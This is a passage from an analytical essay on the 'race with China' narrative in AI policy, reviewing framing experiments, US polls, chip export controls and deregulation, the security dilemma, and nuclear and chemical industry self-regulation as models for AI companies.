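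Later research suggests that the study was less natural than Sherif's account implied. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist and writer Gina Perry described an earlier camp that Sherif ran in New York State in 1953, where the boys got to know one another before the staff divided them. The staff tried to stir up trouble between the groups, but the boys came to suspect the adults and stayed friendly, and Sherif abandoned the study. At Robbers Cave, in Oklahoma, he kept the groups apart from the start. Perry also argued that the adults there did more to encourage the fighting than the published account admitted. The study was also a single one of 22 boys from similar backgrounds, with no comparison group. It shows that competition for a prize can produce hostility and that joint work can reduce it, but the failed camp suggests that existing friendships may prevent the hostility.

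### The Wall Street Game

A more direct test of framing is to change only the name of a situation, as Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross did in *The Name of the Game* (2004). They asked advisers in Stanford University dormitories to nominate students who seemed especially likely to cooperate or to defect. The students then played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. The researchers told half of them it was the "Wall Street Game" and the other half it was the "Community Game". In the first round, about one third of the students cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two thirds in the Community Game. The students' reputations made almost no difference, although the advisers had expected them to matter. The researchers found a similar effect among trainee pilots in the Israeli air force, whose instructors also failed to predict who would cooperate.

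The game's name could have changed what the students wanted or what they expected from each other. Expectations should not matter in a strict prisoner's dilemma, but many people would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner, even if they earn less by doing so. For them, a game with the monetary payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is really a stag hunt, in which they prefer to cooperate if they are confident enough that the other player will too. A name that raises their trust can give them that confidence.

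Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues separated the two explanations in *Social Framing Effects: Preferences or Beliefs?* (2012). They first replicated the main finding that people cooperate more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". Then they had the players move one after the other, so that the second player knew what the first had done. If the word "community" made people want to cooperate, it should still have made the second player more cooperative, but the effect of the name vanished. It also vanished when only one of the two players controlled their own move. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name affects cooperation mainly through players' beliefs about each other.

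This makes the original result less alarming, but also less useful to anyone hoping to produce cooperation by changing the vocabulary. The students knew almost nothing about their partners, so the name was one of the few clues they had. AI companies can look at each other's past releases, published tests and hiring. If the finding carries over to them, talk of a race should do the most damage where rivals know the least about each other's plans, and reliable verification should weaken its effect.

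### Offers from an opponent

Adversarial framing can also change how people judge a proposal. Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think worse of an offer because an opponent made it. Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues showed this in the last years of the Cold War by asking people in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Everyone heard the same plan, but the researchers varied who they said had proposed it. When they attributed it to Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev.

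Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward and colleagues found the same pattern in 2002 with a real peace proposal written by the Israeli government. Jewish Israelis rated their own government's proposal lower when they believed it came from the Palestinians.

Some of this suspicion may be reasonable. A person who has no time to study a treaty can learn something from who proposed it, and in a true contest, anything that pleases the opponent is probably bad for one's own side. The inference is much weaker in a stag hunt, because a good agreement there should please both sides. An adversarial framing can therefore sustain itself. If Americans see AI safety purely as a contest with China, a Chinese proposal for joint testing will look like a trick, and when they reject it, China will have more reason to see a contest too.

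In the Bay Area study, support for the plan was only 10 percentage points lower when it was attributed to neutral analysts instead of Reagan, but 46 points lower when it was attributed to Gorbachev. Proposals for AI agreements may therefore stand a better chance if they come from a mixed group, such as the Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024, although none of these studies tested an AI proposal.

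### Messages about an AI arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested framings of AI itself in a survey of 2,000 American adults, published by the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), a research group then based at Oxford. All of the respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and the other three each read one of these messages:

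- The nationalist message said that some military and technology leaders wanted the US to invest much more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the project that built the first atomic bomb.
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to use military systems that they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- The "common humanity" message gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation or could be used for the good of the world.

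The respondents then said how much they agreed that the US should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The table shows the weighted results from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* and the correlations between the two answers from its *Appendix C*.

| Message | Agree with military investment | Disagree with military investment | Agree with cooperation | Correlation |
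|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | −0.06 |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | −0.03 |
| War risk | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | −0.12 |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | −0.01 |

Only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect, and only on military investment. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI says that the message reduced agreement "by 27%". This figure is easy to misread because it appears to be a relative fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to about 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. The share who agreed fell by about 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by about 6. The word "slightly" in the report's *Executive summary* describes the size of the effect better.

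Even this small effect calls for some caution. Three messages and two questions make six comparisons, and if these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. It is also odd that the war-risk message worked and the common humanity message did not, since both gave the same warning and differed only in the quotation. Musk's mention of a world war may have been more vivid, or the difference may be due to chance.

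The experiment is a weak test of adversarial framing. All participants, including the comparison group, had read about an arms race, so the nationalist message could only add to that framing. The common humanity message also said little about the shared interests of Americans and Chinese.

The correlations may be more informative than the effects of the messages. Across the whole sample, support for cooperation with China was almost unrelated to support for military investment (a correlation of −0.05). Respondents did not treat these policies as opposites, though many people in the debate do. They moved slightly toward that view after reading about the risk of war.

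The survey took place in 2018, before most Americans had used a chatbot, and newer experiments have done little to settle the question. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an online post, asked 42 readers of a Telegram channel to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China. About half first imagined being a US president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough. This may have raised their estimates, but groups of about 21 can reliably reveal only a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations or more, nearly three times the average favouritism in Balliet's review. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) had a much larger sample, 2,142 Americans, and found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation. Short messages can evidently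 change opinions on AI policy, but these had nothing to do with rivalry.

### Polls on safety and staying ahead of China

Recent American polls seem to show that the public rejects the argument for racing China on AI. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the US lead over China. A majority chose stricter rules (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

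Other polls seem to show the opposite. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) took this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that the US must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) used different answer options and found that only 43% called US leadership extremely or very important, while another 34% called it somewhat important. Neither survey question mentioned any downside.

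These results are compatible, since voters seem to want both stricter rules and an American lead, and they choose safety when a pollster makes them pick one. An earlier Change Research poll, from March 2025, found majorities for each, much as Zhang and Dafoe's respondents supported both investment and cooperation.

The wording of the choice also matters. A 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach, found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. But TIME reported that the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people may have chosen it for safety or to oppose an enemy. A March 2026 poll found guardrails more popular than leading China in technology, but its sponsor also had a stake in the answer.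 According to Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, the sponsor was a coalition of artists and creative organisations whose work AI threatens.

Asking people about a trade-off, even in neutral words, reveals little about how a framing changes their answers. To measure that, a pollster has to compare people who saw the framing with similar people who did not. Suppose that 75% of voters want stricter rules when the question doesn't mention China, and 55% do when it includes a warning that China might take the lead. A poll that asked only the second question would correctly report that most voters choose safety over beating China, but it would miss that the warning lowered support for the rules by 20 points.

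A forced choice also makes respondents accept that the trade-off exists. Someone who thinks safer products would help American companies has no way to say so. Respondents also give up nothing when they answer, so the poll cannot show how they would react to a Chinese breakthrough or to a politician who blamed safety rules for it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) avoided some of these problems. In December 2025, the researchers showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulations. Each regulation aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random, so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. People chose regulations aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at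 innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other features. The two regulations in a pair often had the same aim, and when the aims differed, people chose safety roughly six times in ten.

The preference for safety appeared in every country, although in China it was too small to be statistically significant. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, where public opinion also reflects a country's competitive position. If they are right, people in the US and China, the two countries whose cooperation matters most, may be the least inclined to share authority over AI. The study did not mention a race or a rival, though, so it cannot show whether framing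 influenced these preferences.

### From students and voters to decision-makers

The evidence is strongest for quick decisions about strangers. Students and schoolboys can favour a group they joined minutes earlier, and giving a small game a competitive name can halve the rate of cooperation. The evidence about AI is much thinner. One message about the risk of war slightly reduced Americans' support for military investment, and a nationalist message had no detectable effect.

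The people who decide whether to delay a model or sign an agreement have advisers, some knowledge of their rivals and months to think, which should make a mere name matter less. But their careers may depend on winning, and many have spent years inside one of the competing groups. Their views may also differ from the public's even before any framing. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did.

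Framing plausibly affects experienced political leaders too. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that political scientists tend to exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. But an AI executive's decision about a release is very different from answering a survey question, and none of the experiments here tested such a decision.

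## What has the "race with China" argument done to AI policy?

American policy since 2017 is better evidence than experiments on framing, which cannot show whether years of talk about a race have changed laws and budgets. The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are racing for decisive AI dominance and that the US must win. Since 2017, companies, officials and campaigners have between them used it to support bigger military budgets, fewer rules for AI companies, and both limits on chip exports and the loosening of those limits.

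### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how quickly American technology and defence firms reacted. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people.) One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

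Mark Zuckerberg used the "race with China" argument against regulation in 2018, when he testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. He said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Two military suppliers, Palantir and Scale AI, used the same argument to urge the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and both won large contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

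The National Security Commission on AI gave the argument official backing in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the industry. The commission warned that the US was underprepared for China's progress and recommended more federal research funding, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

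In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. WIRED traced the restrictions to a few officials with overlapping careers. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked for the commission and had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. ChatGPT came out a month after the restrictions, and three ideas then spread among American officials: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who believed all three had a strong reason to deny China the chips.

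### The race as an argument against rules

Officials used the race to justify restricting China, and companies also used it to resist restrictions on themselves. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. His veto does not show that the warning about China changed the outcome.

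Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump was right to revoke the order, because Biden had held American companies back without asking whether China would hold back its own.

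The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. Its opening line described a race for "global dominance", which the administration hoped to win by getting the world to adopt American technology. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the military.

The administration also loosened some export controls. In 2025 it decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, which angered many national security experts (*Great Power Antinomies*, Phenomenal World, 2025). Sacks thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own.

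The argument did not always succeed. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters ran advertisements with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand" (quoted in Lawfare), but Congress did not enact the ban.

### Is China racing?

Critics warned about the language of an AI "race" almost as soon as it appeared. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of a real race from the dangers of talking about one. They thought either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also accepted that the talk reflected real changes, including China's ambitions and competition between companies for a small number of talented researchers.

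Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, arguing that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the Chinese government was not trying to reach AGI first. He said the race to AGI was mainly between American companies, and that many of the people who warned about China stood to gain from investment or looser rules. He worried most that the story could come true if China came to believe it had to race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his paper at length.

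Official Chinese plans give this view some support. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of the government's influential advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term suggests a general-purpose tool more than a single decisive invention. But the promise goes further than the AI+ Initiative, so it may be a small step towards making AGI a goal.

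Chinese companies are less cautious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. They have had less money to spend on it than American companies. Zhipu raised about 2 billion dollars from private investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone invested 13 billion in OpenAI. That comparison excludes what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits. Amadori and colleagues also cite a Chinese announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about 140 billion dollars) for AI and robotics, although that money could just as easily go towards the government's industrial plans as towards a race to AGI.

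Low spending is also ambiguous evidence of what China wants. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. From the outside, a company that would race if it could buy the chips looks much like one that doesn't want to race. If export controls are what is keeping China from racing, it would be a mistake to lift them because China isn't racing.

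Part of the disagreement is about the word "race". Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest against the claim that the Chinese state is rushing to build AGI in order to dominate the world. It is weaker against the claim that the two countries are competing for economic and military advantage, which he and Loke accept. China does not have to believe in AGI to want better drones, cyberweapons or intelligence analysis, and the US has reason to worry about them either way. The online essay *China won't win the AI race* suggests that a gradual advantage could look like more reason to race than a sudden one. But if the competition has no finish line, there is less reason to treat a few months' delay for safety testing as a disaster. Lawfare makes a similar point about military AI, where capabilities accumulate and there is no single moment at which one side wins.

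### The security dilemma

The fear that the race story will become self-fulfilling reflects what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to protect itself. One state's defensive measures can look like threats to another, which responds with its own. Both may end up less safe, even if neither wanted to attack.

The trust threshold shows how this can happen between two reasonable governments. Suppose they are in the stag hunt with a threshold of two thirds, and Beijing puts the chance that Washington will cooperate at 70%. Beijing should then cooperate. Now Washington tightens its chip controls. Beijing thinks a government planning to defect would certainly do this, and a government planning to cooperate would do it 60% of the time as a precaution. Its trust should fall to 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.30), or about 58%, which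 is below the threshold, so it should now defect. If the controls really were a precaution, Washington has caused a rival that would have cooperated to defect, and will probably see Beijing's response as proof that the controls were necessary.

AI may make the problem worse than it was with earlier weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that inspectors can count planes and missiles, but nobody can count AI capabilities that way. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it was ahead, or that it was about to fall behind. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that the race narrative encourages officials to see even precautions as strategic moves, and makes it politically difficult to propose cooperation without seeming to give something up.

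Chip controls are the clearest example so far. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which the US tightens its controls and China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a dispute about AI could worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which already risks war.

But a security dilemma is only one possible explanation for hostility. It applies when both sides mainly want to be safe and misread each other. The chip controls were partly meant to slow China down, so Beijing did not misread them when it saw them that way. And if one side wants to dominate, reassuring it may only give it time. Neither government can use the theory to work out which kind of rival it faces.

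### Do fewer rules produce a lead?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) asks whether removing safety rules would help a country win an AI race, setting aside whether such a race exists. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would help, and argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: a lead gained by deregulating will last, rules slow innovation a great deal, and the extra speed adds more to national security than oversight would.

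Abiri disputes the first assumption, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Supporters of racing can use the same figures to show that China is close behind. The important question is whether a lead of a few months could become permanent. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks it could, if AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed up their own development. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of this, but they also cite analysts who expect espionage to wipe out any lead. If rivals can copy each advance within months, a country gains very little by giving up its safety rules.

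The second assumption is harder to judge. Abiri says that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry and helped to create electric-car makers such as Tesla and BYD. A 2017 review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is reassuring about regulation in general, but it is weaker evidence about a rule that delays a model by three months when the company's lead is only four months.

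The third assumption is that the extra speed makes a country safer, and whether it does depends on the rule. A requirement to protect models from theft would probably lengthen a lead. Testing a model for its ability to help design biological weapons protects the country that requires it, because terrorists could use an American model against Americans. But American rules do not bind Chinese developers, so the test would prevent much less harm if a Chinese company published an equally dangerous model that anyone could download. Abiri's argument is therefore strongest for rules that reduce dangers from a country's own systems.

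Chip controls may be more likely than deregulation to produce a lasting lead, because software and ideas spread easily but chip factories are hard to copy. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the analyst Chris McGuire says that total computing power on each side is the key factor, and that China now has to make its AI chips at home. Someone could consistently support export controls for this reason and still reject the claim that safety rules would make the US lose the race.

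### Racing to buy time for safety

Some people who take AI's dangers seriously have also argued for staying ahead of China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out an "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly and limit its rivals' access to chips. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing with it and supported democracy. Countries that refused would face a coalition with superior military power.

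Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the US slow down at the most dangerous moment. A country two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front, while a country two months ahead could not. He expected China to accept a deal once it was clear that the US would win. The US would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for limits on dangerous AI.

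The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports part of this argument. In it, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. But if the effort to get ahead also doubles the enmity, the chance of disaster stays at 60%. So a larger lead makes the world safer only if the leader can gain it without making each side see the other's victory as much worse. That would be difficult under the entente strategy, which involves openly threatening countries that do not join.

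In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) object that the reasons for racing are also reasons to expect disaster. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a state about to lose the race would have a strong motive to attack before its rival finished. Rushing would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own system. If the winner kept control, whoever commanded the system could use it against democracy at home. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive can reject this argument, but that doubt also weakens the case for accepting any risk to win the race.

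Rendall and colleagues argue, more practically, that a lead over China helps safety only if the leader uses the extra time for it, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Companies might not either, because the leading American developer has American rivals close behind it. A two-year lead over China does little to help a company slow down if it is only two months ahead of an American rival, unless the government makes both companies slow down.

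Supporters of racing usually claim, according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, that China would race whatever the US did, so American restraint would only change who won. That would be a good argument for racing if it were true and if an American victory were much safer than a Chinese one. The evidence on Chinese plans makes the claim doubtful for AGI, at least for now. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in a Perry World House collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that speeding up AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. Advanced AI might help governments avoid misjudging each other or check that a rival is keeping to an arms agreement. But governments would first have to get through the race without a war or a loss of control.

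### Does the narrative drive policy?

People who accepted the race narrative wanted different policies, so the narrative did not determine policy. Sacks, Amodei, Nvidia and Anthropic all said that they wanted the US to stay ahead. After DeepSeek released R1, Sacks cited it in support of deregulation, while Amodei wrote an essay in favour of export controls. Nvidia said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", while Anthropic wanted fewer advanced chips sold to China.

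Beliefs about AGI explain part of the disagreement over selling chips to China. Many officials under Biden thought AGI was near and would be decisive. Several of Trump's advisers think it is a long way off. On that view, the competition is for market share, and selling more chips can look like winning. Commercial interests explain some of the rest. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic's models compete with Chinese models that would improve if their makers had more chips.

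There is good evidence that companies have used the narrative to promote policies they already wanted. OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, including looser copyright rules for training data. Fear of China was probably not the company's main reason for wanting free training data. Self-interest does not make the argument wrong, though. A chip company that says export controls backfire could be right, and so could Anthropic, which says they work. Critics have interests as well. *The three main doctrines* has four authors, two of whom work for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence. Transformer's article and the paper it draws on are not independent sources, because the article's author wrote the paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

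The strongest evidence that the race narrative changed a policy decision comes from the 2022 chip controls. They cost American chipmakers sales, and the officials behind them were not selling AI. Axios reported that Biden's senior officials brought up China in every background conversation and said that every move was meant to keep it from winning. People have less reason to exaggerate their motives in private than in an advertisement. Even so, fear of a Chinese AGI was only one possible motive, since a government worried about ordinary military competition might have restricted the same chips.

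The case is weaker for domestic deregulation. Technology companies have long opposed regulation, and Trump had promised to cut rules of many kinds. The narrative probably gave companies a better argument, because it let them present their wish to avoid safety tests as a matter of national security. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. The failure of the ban on state laws shows that this is an exaggeration.

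The effect on cooperation may be larger than the effect on any one law. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant said its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. A politician who expects that reaction may never propose an agreement, and no record of policy decisions would include the missing proposal. The narrative has not made agreement impossible, however, since Trump announced his guardrails with Xi only days after the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls.

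## When have competing companies policed their own safety?

American AI companies compete with one another as well as with China, and they do not have to wait for a government to write safety rules. An industry can regulate itself by writing its own rules and applying them to its companies, as two American industries tried to do after disasters in the late twentieth century. The nuclear industry's scheme probably made its plants safer. Companies in the chemical industry's scheme seem to have polluted more than similar companies outside it, although they may have had fewer accidents.

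### How nuclear companies inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US operator has belonged to it since. When INPO published its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), it had about 360 staff and a yearly budget of $81.6 million, most of it from members' fees. Its board consisted of executives from the companies it inspected.

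INPO visited each plant about every two years. A team of 15 to 20 people, some of them from other utilities, observed the plant's staff, including its operators in simulator exercises. The team judged the plant by standards that the industry had helped to write and that often went beyond what the law required. INPO then gave the company a report and privately gave its chief executive a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety), along with any suspicions too subjective for the report. Both sides kept the results confidential.

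The chief executives also put pressure on one another. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), they met several times a year and had to attend a meeting about the inspections. Michael Morris, who chaired a power company with dozens of plants, said he always knew what was going on at its two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

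If a company ignored INPO's findings, INPO could complain to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO had not suspended any company by 2007, but a suspended company would have struggled to get insurance. The industry's joint insurer could also read INPO's inspection reports. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers still use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

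The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could also close a plant. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that INPO twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Rees argued in his 1994 book that the nuclear companies were "hostages of each other". A bad accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so a careful company had a selfish reason to worry about a careless one. For example, the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan led Germany to close its own nuclear plants. Devanney, who writes a blog critical of the NRC, points out that American operators also had a direct financial tie, because the law on nuclear liability in effect made them each other's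 insurers.

### How much credit does INPO deserve?

In the early 1980s the typical US nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have made by running at full power all year, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and accident rates among workers had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

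These figures come from INPO, and they measure everyday reliability better than the risk of a meltdown. A plant can run smoothly for years while a serious fault develops. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO partly blamed the plant's weak safety culture, which INPO's own regular inspections had failed to correct.

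It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the operators gained decades of experience. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), but Rees thought INPO had been highly successful. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO had made today's level of safety possible and that its inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". These opinions are informed, but they don't measure INPO's effect.

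INPO also had the advantage that safety was often profitable. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. According to Camacho, modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

The NRC may have been a less fierce regulator than Rees's "gorilla" suggests. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by a group that monitors the US government, accuses the NRC of giving in to the industry in the 1980s. Political scientists call this regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to favour the interests of the firms they are meant to govern. If POGO is right, strict regulation cannot fully explain INPO's early progress, but the NRC's power to close a plant may have been enough of a threat to prompt it.

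### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association started a programme called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members. The association had about 180 members a decade later.

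The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but King and Lenox point out that they didn't specify what companies had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it could choose by how much, and it could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

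King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that US law requires from chemical plants, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant with others of its size and type.

Companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm. They found no sign that it helped its members. Emissions from the whole industry fell by almost half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members.

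The main difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If a company joined because it found its pollution hard to cut, its record would look bad even if the programme helped. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to solve this by using factors that affected whether a company joined but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might make the company more likely to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method would fail if the company responded to the pressure by cleaning up the New Jersey plant and then used the same technology in Louisiana, because the pressure would then have affected Louisiana's pollution independently of the programme.

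Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so joining cancelled out about three and a half years of progress. The size of this effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found increases of 7 to 9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some analyses. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

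King and Lenox had already suggested how such a programme could make things worse. A company with a poor record can join to benefit from the other members' reputation, which economists call adverse selection. Once it has joined, it has less to fear from critics and can make less effort (moral hazard). Officials may also scrutinise members less. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned visits from federal workplace safety inspectors than non-members.

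The two economists who found the 15.9% increase in pollution reached a much more favourable result on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Another statistical method gave a figure of only 0.66 accidents, but both estimates suggest that the programme helped. One possible reason for the better result on accidents is that an explosion costs the company itself a lot of money and is clearly its fault, while a small rise in emissions mostly harms other people, few of whom notice.

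### What outside certification changed

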